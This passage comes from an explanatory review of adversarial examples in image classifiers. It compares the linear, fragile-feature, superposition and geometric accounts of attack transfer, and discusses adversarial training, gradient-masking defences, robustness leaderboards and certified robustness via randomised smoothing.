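This is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_j). The entry of δ for any other class therefore depends on how much that class's direction overlaps with the directions of t and j.

They compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. The match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the two should nearly agree with or without superposition. The formula is the input gradient of the target's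 lead, and projected gradient descent follows a closely related gradient.

Varying the number of classes is a better test. When each class had its own dimension, none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget tested produced an adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct class. The table shows robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2 as more classes shared each dimension. Attacks that changed the correct class may also count as errors here, which would explain why the figures for one class per dimension are below 100%.

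| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

They also found that attacks transfer more often between networks whose class directions have similar arrangements.

They tested real images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but not the full ImageNet. In vision transformers and other networks, they inserted a narrow layer just before the logits. The number of dimensions in this layer ranged from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 with two dimensions and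 0.16 with ten. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33 as the layer widened.

All ten logits depend on just two dimensions, so an attack almost inevitably affects the other classes too. The correlation therefore shows that the overlaps influence what form an attack takes, but not that they make it possible.

### Fragile networks with room to spare

Robust accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 experiments is a more direct test, and it gives the superposition view little support. From the narrowest layer to the widest, the average overlap between class directions at the last layer fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues instead present these figures as evidence that the narrow layer does not make networks fragile merely by reducing their capacity.

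A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions in the layer before its logits, more than enough for ImageNet's thousand classes. Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had only ten classes to separate, yet it lost all its accuracy under attack. Superposition could still be responsible if it occurs in earlier layers, where a network may store many thousands of features. Testing this would require changing the amount of superposition throughout a full-size network without changing its task or training, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

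Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Karpathy's linear classifier supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because invisible changes to an image can fool the classifier even though it has no hidden layer in which to compress features.

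## Why one image fools many networks

All four explanations can account for errors on slightly altered photographs, so they are hard to compare on a single network. They differ more in how they explain transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools another, even one with a different design or different training images. A good explanation must therefore account for why separately trained networks fail on the same image and sometimes give the same wrong answer.

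### The first evidence, from digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network with the same layer sizes as the first on the other half. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The researchers then altered every test digit just enough to fool the first network and tested the other two on the altered digits. The table shows how many digits those two got wrong. The sizes of the alterations are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

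| Change to the test digits | Second network, same half | Third network, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The error rate is only 5.9% because these perturbations barely cross the first network's boundary, so they fail wherever another network's boundary lies slightly farther out. Lengthening them by about 60% without changing their direction raised the third network's error to 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. A transfer rate therefore means little without the size of the perturbation. The first and third networks shared no training digits, yet they were sensitive to some of the same directions.

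Transfer is also not symmetric. Enlarged examples made on the third network fooled the first only 27% of the time.

### Transfer between ImageNet networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether adversarial images transfer between five ImageNet networks: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 100 validation photographs that all five networks classified correctly.

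Untargeted examples made on one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Having a similar design gave little advantage. Examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, while examples from the two larger ResNets fooled it 82% and 79% of the time. But the changes were easily visible, averaging about 23 grey levels per value, more than ten times the distortion in the ostrich experiment. Changes below 2 levels still fooled the network they were made on, but transferred poorly to the others.

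Targeted examples almost never kept their target. Another network gave the chosen label to at most 4% of them.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once, by raising the average probability that the four gave to the target class, and tested the result on the fifth. The fifth network now assigned the target class to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images, with changes of about 30 levels. The untargeted version fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with a smaller change than before, about 17 levels. This may be because a perturbation tuned to one network's peculiarities does little to the other three, so the attack needs a perturbation that affects all four.

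They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose training data and network they did not know. They judged that 76% of the images made using four networks received labels unrelated to the real object, and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Newer attacks and transformers

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many later attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often untargeted examples made on ResNet-50 fooled each network. ViT and Swin are transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with each other instead of sliding filters across the image.

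| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Ten plain steps beat a single step on ResNet-50 itself but did worse on every other network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the attack adapts to details that only ResNet-50 has. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces the problem. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations of the image, so the resulting change works under all of them.

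The rates include any images that the network would have misclassified without an attack, so 7.5% on ViT may mean hardly any transfer. The OPS results show that transformers and convolutional networks share many weaknesses, though the plain attack alone might suggest that their weaknesses are separate. In the other direction, the best attack on ViT fooled ResNet-50 on 76.8% of the images and VGG-16 on 90.1%.

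A good enough attack can also make other networks give the label the attacker chose. One attack, which used only ResNet-50 and searched for the most useful image transformations at each of 300 steps, made VGG-16 give the chosen label to 80.5% of the images and ViT to 41.5%. The 4% that Liu and colleagues measured was therefore mostly due to the limits of attacks in 2016.

### One perturbation for most photographs

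The adversarial examples so far were each made for one photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most photographs. Their method takes a set of training photographs and starts with v = 0:

1. Take the next photograph x and check whether the network still gives x + v the label it gave x.
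2. If it does, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that moves x + v across the decision boundary, and add this change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, move it to the nearest perturbation within the budget.
4. Continue through the set, several times if necessary, until v changes the labels of the desired share of photographs.

They used 10,000 photographs, about ten per class, and tried two limits on the size of v. The first let each pixel value change by up to 10 grey levels. The second capped the L2 norm at 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 4% of a typical photograph's norm. The first two columns of figures below give the share of the 50,000 validation photographs whose label changed on the network used to compute v. The last column gives the range over the other five networks for the 10-level limit.

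| Network used to compute v | 10 grey levels | L2 norm of 2,000 | Other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 54–74% |

These figures measure changed labels rather than lost accuracy, because some of the photographs already had a wrong label. A random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. With only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, the method found a perturbation that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

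GoogLeNet gave most of the altered photographs one of a few dominant labels. For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that the network gave to most of the altered images. The classes fell into separate groups, and nearly all the classes in a group received the same new label. Nobody had chosen these labels, since the method only requires the label to change. The researchers suspect that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image.

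"Universal adversarial perturbations" investigates why one perturbation works on so many photographs by comparing the directions of DeepFool's perturbations, each of which points straight at the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, these directions are parallel for all images. If they were unrelated in a deep network, a universal perturbation would need a norm near 20,000, about the same as random noise that fools the network. On CaffeNet, a small number of dimensions captured most of the directions collected from many photographs. A random vector from the 100 most important dimensions, with a norm of 2,000, changed the labels of 38% of new photographs. The boundaries near different photographs therefore have related orientations, though they are far from parallel.

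*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to CLIP models. Its perturbation, limited to 12/255, makes a model's internal description of the altered picture as different as possible from that of the original. The method used a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP image networks and, at each step, attacked a few of those the perturbation had so far fooled least. The perturbation also worked on CLIP networks outside the pool and on larger models that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Bigger pools gave better transfer. CLIP learns from captions, so networks can share a weakness without having trained on ImageNet's thousand labels.

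### Shared weights

On the linear view, a long enough perturbation fools any network whose loss rises in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, and that training this classifier on different samples of the data gives nearly the same result because learning generalises. If so, the networks should misclassify the same images and assign them the same wrong classes.

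One experiment tested this on MNIST by giving adversarial examples made on a maxout network to two other classifiers. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is far less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Independent networks would agree only 11% of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

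The difference between the two networks supports the linear view, but the 54.3% is harder for that view to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that even the radial basis function network behaves partly like a linear one. Every network may also tend to mistake images for the same few digits, as happens with the dominant labels on ImageNet, and this would raise the agreement even if the networks' weights were not similar. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

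Liu and colleagues thought the explanation failed on ImageNet because the input gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long perturbation can work even when it is poorly aligned with the best direction. A change of 23 grey levels is about 18% of a typical photograph's norm, more than 90 times the length DeepFool needed for GoogLeNet. If GoogLeNet were linear, a perturbation that long would cross the boundary with a cosine of only 0.011 between its direction and the best one. Random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.011 would be well above chance and still look perpendicular. A change of 2 levels would need a cosine of about 0.12, which may be why the small perturbations transferred so badly.

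This calculation only partly supports the linear view. Networks are clearly nonlinear over 23 grey levels, so their gradients at the original photograph poorly predict their behaviour at that distance. The view also does not explain why the gradients would align slightly, except that the networks learned from similar data.

### Shared patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile patterns that many networks learn. If this is right, the designs that learn most from ResNet-50's fragile patterns should also be the easiest to fool with its adversarial examples. They trained five designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and given shifted labels, and measured how well each design classified unaltered photographs. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of the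 same five designs. The designs that learned more from the perturbed images were fooled more often. With only five designs, however, the correlation could have another cause, since a design that resembles ResNet-50 in any important way might score high on both measures.

Nakkiran's perturbations are stronger evidence because they hardly transferred and also taught new networks almost nothing about real photographs, even though he set out to remove only one of these properties. His result also shows that a network's errors near an image can be unique to that network, so whatever explains transfer need not explain every adversarial example.

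Some of the patterns that networks share may hold only in their training data. In the digit experiment, adversarial examples transferred much more often between networks trained on the same half of the data than between networks trained on different halves, even though the layer sizes differed. Some of the patterns shared by networks trained on the same half probably came from quirks of those 30,000 digits.

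### Shared arrangements of features

On the superposition view, an attack exploits the overlaps between features, so it should transfer to networks whose features overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on their artificial task, with seven classes stored in two dimensions. For each of three versions of the data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

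When the inputs for different classes were independent, each network arranged the seven directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in pairs that tended to occur together, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often occurred together, every network placed its directions in the same order, and 98% transferred.

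The rise from 5% to 98% doesn't show that superposition is the cause. The networks in this task are linear, and their logits depend almost entirely on the dot products between feature directions. Two networks with the same arrangement of feature directions, even if one is rotated relative to the other, therefore compute nearly the same logits for every input. An image that fools one will nearly always fool the other, whether or not any features overlap.

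Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make this point in general form. Let φ(x) be a network's internal output for an image x, and w the weights that turn it into a score. Build a second network by applying an invertible matrix to both:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give every image the same score, so any change to the pixels affects both scores equally. But Q may stretch the space as well as rotate it, so the angles between features can be quite different in the second network. Networks can therefore share all their adversarial examples even when their features are arranged differently.

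A perturbation added to φ(x), unlike one added to the image, mostly fails to transfer to a second network. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the size of the effect on the second network averages only about √(2/(πH)) of that on the first, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions, and the effect is as likely to help the correct class as to hurt it. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Pixel perturbations made for one network worked nearly as well on the others. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though some worked at the first layer, where the networks have presumably diverged least.

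Superposition might still influence which function a network learns, and therefore which attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts had similar overlaps between their class directions, with a correlation of 0.80 even when the last layer had a dimension for every class. Their account depends on this similarity, but it would also appear if the networks had simply learned the same patterns from the same photographs.

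### What the geometric view must add

The argument about spheres gives the distance from an image to one network's errors, but it doesn't imply that another network's errors are in the same place. Suppose two networks each misclassify a cap covering 1% of the sphere, and the caps point in random directions. A typical image is about 0.006 from the first cap. Moving it twice that far in the first cap's direction brings it only about 0.00003 closer to the second, because the two directions are almost perpendicular. The same change would almost never fool the second network too.

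The geometric view therefore needs a reason why different networks' errors coincide. Liu and colleagues showed that they do, at least around one photograph of an anemone fish. They took a flat slice through image space, along VGG-16's gradient and one random direction, and marked where each of the five networks stopped classifying the image as "anemone fish". The five boundaries nearly matched. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets, but much farther out the networks' labels differed. The training data and the networks' similar designs could each explain the match, but neither explanation comes from the geometry.

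### A result that would separate the accounts

Most of these experiments compare networks trained on the same or similar photographs. Such networks have similar gradients, fragile patterns and feature overlaps, so high transfer between them fits the linear view, the fragile-pattern view and the superposition view equally well. An experiment to separate these views would have to change one of the three properties while holding the other two as steady as possible.

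One way to test the fragile-pattern view would be to make two copies of the ImageNet training set with the same visible objects but different faint patterns for each class, then train a network of the same design on each. If the view is right, adversarial images made for one network should fool the other far less often than they would if both had trained on the same copy. If the images still often fooled both networks, shared patterns could not be the main cause.

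To test superposition, researchers could keep the photographs fixed and add a term to the training loss that pushes one network's features into a different arrangement. They could then use the relabelling experiment to check that both networks still learn the same fragile patterns. If the networks do and transfer still falls, that would be good evidence that the arrangement itself matters. If the linear view is right, transfer in both experiments should rise and fall with the alignment of the networks' gradients along the whole path of the attack, even where the patterns or the overlaps differ.

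## Whether training can remove the weakness

The four explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of changing how a network learns. If the geometry of high-dimensional space puts errors near almost every photograph, no kind of training can remove them. If networks are fragile because ordinary training rewards every pattern that predicts the label, a training goal that penalises fragile patterns should make them much harder to fool, though probably somewhat less accurate. The linear and superposition explanations lead to less definite predictions: training could help, but it would have to overcome nearly linear units in the first case and layers with too little room for their features in the second.

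### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the most damaging version of each photograph within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. At each step, the software attacks a batch of photographs using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. It must repeat the attack at each step because a perturbation that was the worst for the old weights may have little effect on the new ones.

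For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula. In the four-pixel example, an attack with ε = 0.1 reduces the terrier's lead by 1 for any picture. Ordinary training computes the loss from the original lead of 0.6, which gives 0.44, while adversarial training computes it from the lead after the attack, −0.4, which gives 0.91. Under adversarial training, a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the lead than the attacker can take away.

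In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, each weak number averages η on the correct side, and the attacker can move it by 2η. A weight of size w on that number adds ηw to the correct class's average lead and lets the attacker subtract 2ηw. The best weight under attack is therefore zero, although a classifier that faces no attack does best by using all the weak numbers.

Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so a three-step attack makes training take about four times as much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, put the usual computation at 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training. Some current recipes go through ImageNet 300 times with three attack steps per update, which takes about as much computation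 as 1,200 ordinary passes, compared with about 90 passes for AlexNet.

### A defence against one step

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 on batches of 32 photographs and replaced half of each batch with attacked versions. To save computation, they made each attack with a single gradient step towards the least likely class. They drew the maximum pixel change at random for each image, up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the trained network's top-1 accuracy under three attacks, compared with about 77.5% without an attack.

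| Attack on the trained network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The network did almost as well against the attack it had trained on as it did on clean photographs. It scored 7.5% against an iterated attack, which takes many small steps, at 4/255. That was barely better than the 5.5% of an undefended Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, but it didn't help, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

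Training on random changes did not help, as the linear view predicts. A network trained on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down had 36.6% accuracy under a one-step attack at 4/255, compared with 39.0% for an undefended network.

They trained and tested another network with the fast gradient sign method. It classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly and 87.6% of attacked ones at a perturbation size of 4/255, even though an attack should never raise accuracy.

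Kurakin and colleagues call the cause "label leaking". The attack computes its perturbation from the correct label, and a single step produces a pattern so regular that the network can learn to infer the label from it. A perturbation meant to push the network away from "Sealyham terrier" then helps it identify the picture as a Sealyham terrier. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns were more varied.

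### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack can also fail because it has no useful gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples are nearby. Suppose the four-pixel classifier replaces its lead d with +5 when d is positive and −5 when it is negative. It gives the same answers as before, and the picture (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) still fools it. But its output is now constant on each side of the boundary, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged. A researcher who ran only that attack would wrongly conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust.

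In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed an ImageNet defence that failed under a stronger attack. The defence adds a term to the adversarial training loss that penalises differences between the logits for a photograph and those for its attacked version. They reported that it raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 1.5% to 27.9%, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and randomly chosen targets.

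A few months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the same limit on the size of the changes to each image but used many more steps, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6%. When they plotted the loss around individual photographs, they found that the training had sometimes made the loss low and bumpy close to the image. A short attack could get stuck on the bumps, while a longer one eventually got past them. A network can reduce the penalty either by becoming less sensitive to all small changes or by making the damaging ones hard for the training attack to find.

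Because of such cases, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) restricts which defences may enter its public leaderboard. It generally excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness when classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. *RobustBench* tests every accepted network with AutoAttack, and lists a lower robustness figure if someone finds a better attack.

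Even AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. A method called MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. This should erase small disturbances, but it also makes the gradient zero wherever values are replaced. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists one such network at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 1.6 points above the original network's 73.71%. When attackers used a smooth substitute for the replacement step to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, or 0.6 points below the original.

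The same thing probably happened on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse at 62.12% under AutoAttack, while Croce and colleagues list it at 58.92%, slightly below the 59.56% for the Swin-L without MeanSparse. These errors are much smaller than the one that discredited logit pairing, but larger than the differences between the top entries on the leaderboard.

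### Current robust accuracy

The usual test on ImageNet has an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table lists selected networks from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which tests each on 5,000 validation photographs. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and XCiT is a transformer.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 76.5% | 0.0% |
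| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified first layers | 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L, first trained to fill in masked images | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The best entry withstands AutoAttack on about three quarters of the photographs it classifies correctly when they are unaltered, while an undefended ResNet-50 withstands it on none.

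Much of the progress seems to come from longer training and larger networks rather than from a new defense. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a then-record 38.61% for a Swin-B trained on only ten passes through the dataset. The leaderboard now lists another Swin-B at 56.16%. The two networks have the same design, so the difference of nearly 18 points must come from how they were trained.

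*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four networks on the same 1,000 validation photographs. All four were trained on three-step attacks at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | 100-step projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
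| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The leaderboard lists this Swin-L at 59.6%. With only 1,000 photographs, chance gives a typical error of about 1.5 points, so the two figures are compatible. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation (random alterations such as crops and colour changes) than the other three networks, so its lower score is not good evidence that convolutional networks are harder to defend. The ConvNeXt-L is also convolutional, and it scores within about two points of the Swin-L.

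Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy further by increasing scale. They trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, and it reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The largest networks in earlier work on adversarial training had about 200 million weights. The web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so a fixed text network from a CLIP model turned each caption into a target for the image network to match. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The billion-weight network is not among the leaderboard's ImageNet entries, but its 71.0% is higher than any of their scores.

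To reduce the computation this takes, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on pictures of 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then finished with a much shorter stage at full size with a three-step attack. They tested this on a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet. Using smaller pictures cut the first stage's computation by three quarters, and the network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 52.5%, compared with 54.5% for full-size training. Without the final stage, it was 39.3%.

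A version of the ViT-B trained with one-step attacks in both stages still scored 50.6% under the 20-step attack, whereas the 2016 Inception v3's accuracy collapsed under attacks with many steps. The training recipes differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but random starts probably contributed. Projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point within the budget, so the network can't rely on a single predictable pattern.

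### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. This is easy to miss on leaderboards, which compare robust networks with each other and not with ordinary networks of the same design. Bunzel compared 30 ImageNet entries from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones scored 8.5 points lower on average. The widest gap was 20.5 points, for a ResNet-50 that scored 55.6% after a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training.

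One of the 30 entries seems to be the undefended ResNet-50 that the leaderboard includes for reference. The average clean accuracy that Bunzel reports, 73.12%, matches the leaderboard's ImageNet table only if that network is counted. Its inclusion would also explain why one entry scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. Without that network, the average drop in accuracy is about 8.8 points.

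The true loss of accuracy could be somewhat larger. Where the ordinary accuracies come from a standard software library, Bunzel used the original training recipes, although newer ones give better results. Some of the robust networks were trained with modern augmentation, which may hide part of the accuracy they lost to adversarial training.

Robust networks have nevertheless become more accurate. Average clean accuracy on the leaderboard rose from 60.3% for entries published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, partly because the networks grew. MixedNUTS, a system that combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy, 81.5%, and still has a robust accuracy of 58.5%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from using a single network for both clean and adversarial images.

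Kurakin and colleagues' one-step adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it gave almost no protection against a strong attack. When Wang and colleagues went from one to three attack steps in the final stage of training a ViT-B, its accuracy under attack rose by 1.9 points and its clean accuracy fell by 2.0.

The network may lose accuracy because it has given up useful but fragile patterns, or because classifying attacked images is harder to learn from the same number of photographs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on seven datasets, of which the closest to full ImageNet was a 50-class version. Adversarial training made networks more resistant to both attacks and random noise, but it widened the gap between their performance on training images and on new ones. Training on random perturbations kept accuracy on unaltered images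 higher and the gap smaller, but gave less resistance to attacks. If the wider gap explains much of the lost accuracy, more data should recover some of it.

### Other norms and larger budgets

A robust accuracy at 4/255 covers only one norm and one budget. A linear score shows why protection under one norm need not carry over to another. The most that an attacker can shift the score is

- L-infinity budget ε: ε × the sum of the weights' sizes
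- L2 budget ε: ε × the square root of the sum of the squared weights

Suppose one classifier gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 each, and another gives a single pixel a weight of 5. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 can shift the first classifier's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.5. An L2 attack with ε = 0.5 can shift the first score by 0.5 and the second by 2.5. Training against the L-infinity attack would therefore favour the second classifier, even though the L2 attack can shift its score five times as far.

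On ImageNet, protection against one type of attack carries over to others to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L-infinity attacks, then tested it against L2 attacks with a budget of 2 and L1 attacks with a budget of 75. The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, so a budget of 75 could turn 25 black pixels completely white. The network beat the previous best L-infinity-trained networks by about 14 points under the L2 attacks and 13 under the L1 attacks.

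Adversarial training may also fail to protect a network against perturbations larger than the budget ε used in training. The training loss covers only perturbations within ε, so it can be low even if a slightly larger one fools the network. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they varied it at random.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling ordinary damage to a picture. On a set of common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, Croce and colleagues report 36.1% accuracy for an L-infinity-trained ImageNet network and 39.5% for an undefended ResNet-50, although the robust network is larger. Fog is especially hard for adversarially trained networks. Under the heaviest fog on CIFAR-10, three of them classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of the images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary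 network. Fog changes most pixels by far more than the perturbations used in training. It also lowers contrast across the whole picture, which may leave few usable patterns for a network that has learned to ignore faint ones.

Reznik and colleagues point out that the training goal directly constrains a network only within the allowed perturbation size around natural images. Farther away, robust networks can classify images differently from people.

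### Guarantees from random noise

Every robust accuracy above is an upper limit. Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit that holds against any attack. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this combined classifier, not to the network inside it.

Suppose the network answers "Sealyham terrier" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who moves the photograph by δ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. The share of "terrier" answers falls fastest if the terrier region has a flat edge at right angles to δ. Even then it falls only to

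Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve lying below t standard deviations. This is still more than half, so the answer stays the same, as long as the L2 norm of δ is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is called the certified radius. Ford and colleagues used the same formula as an estimate for flat boundaries, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a guarantee for boundaries of any shape.

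Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "terrier". Taking p = 0.99 as the true share would give a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, but the true share could be lower. With 99.9% confidence it is at least 0.976, which gives a certified radius of about 0.99. More copies narrow this uncertainty but require more computation. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 1.9.

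Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this radius holds in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, meaning that the smoothed classifier was right on 49% of the test photographs and provably stayed right under any change up to that size.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this figure to 71% in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures, and then gave the result to an accurate ordinary classifier. They did not train either network against attacks.

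A radius of 0.5 is larger than the average L2 norm of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to give Inception v3 any wrong label, but it is small by the leaderboard's standard. Within that radius, a change that moves all 150,528 values equally can move each by less than a third of a grey level. Certifying every change of up to 4 levels this way would take a radius of 6.1. That would require a σ several times larger, and the noise would hide most of the picture.

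### What partial success implies for the four views

The certified results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the geometric view. Suppose photographs were spread evenly over a sphere in pixel space, with typical pixel values of about 0.5, and a classifier got 10% of them wrong. Even if the errors were arranged as favourably as possible, only about 61% of the photographs could be more than 0.5 away from an error. The smoothed classifier of 2022 was provably correct everywhere within that distance for 71% of photographs. More real photographs can therefore be this far from a classifier's errors than an even spread would allow. High dimension may still make robustness hard to achieve, and these results don't show that a classifier could be robust on nearly all of ImageNet at 4/255.

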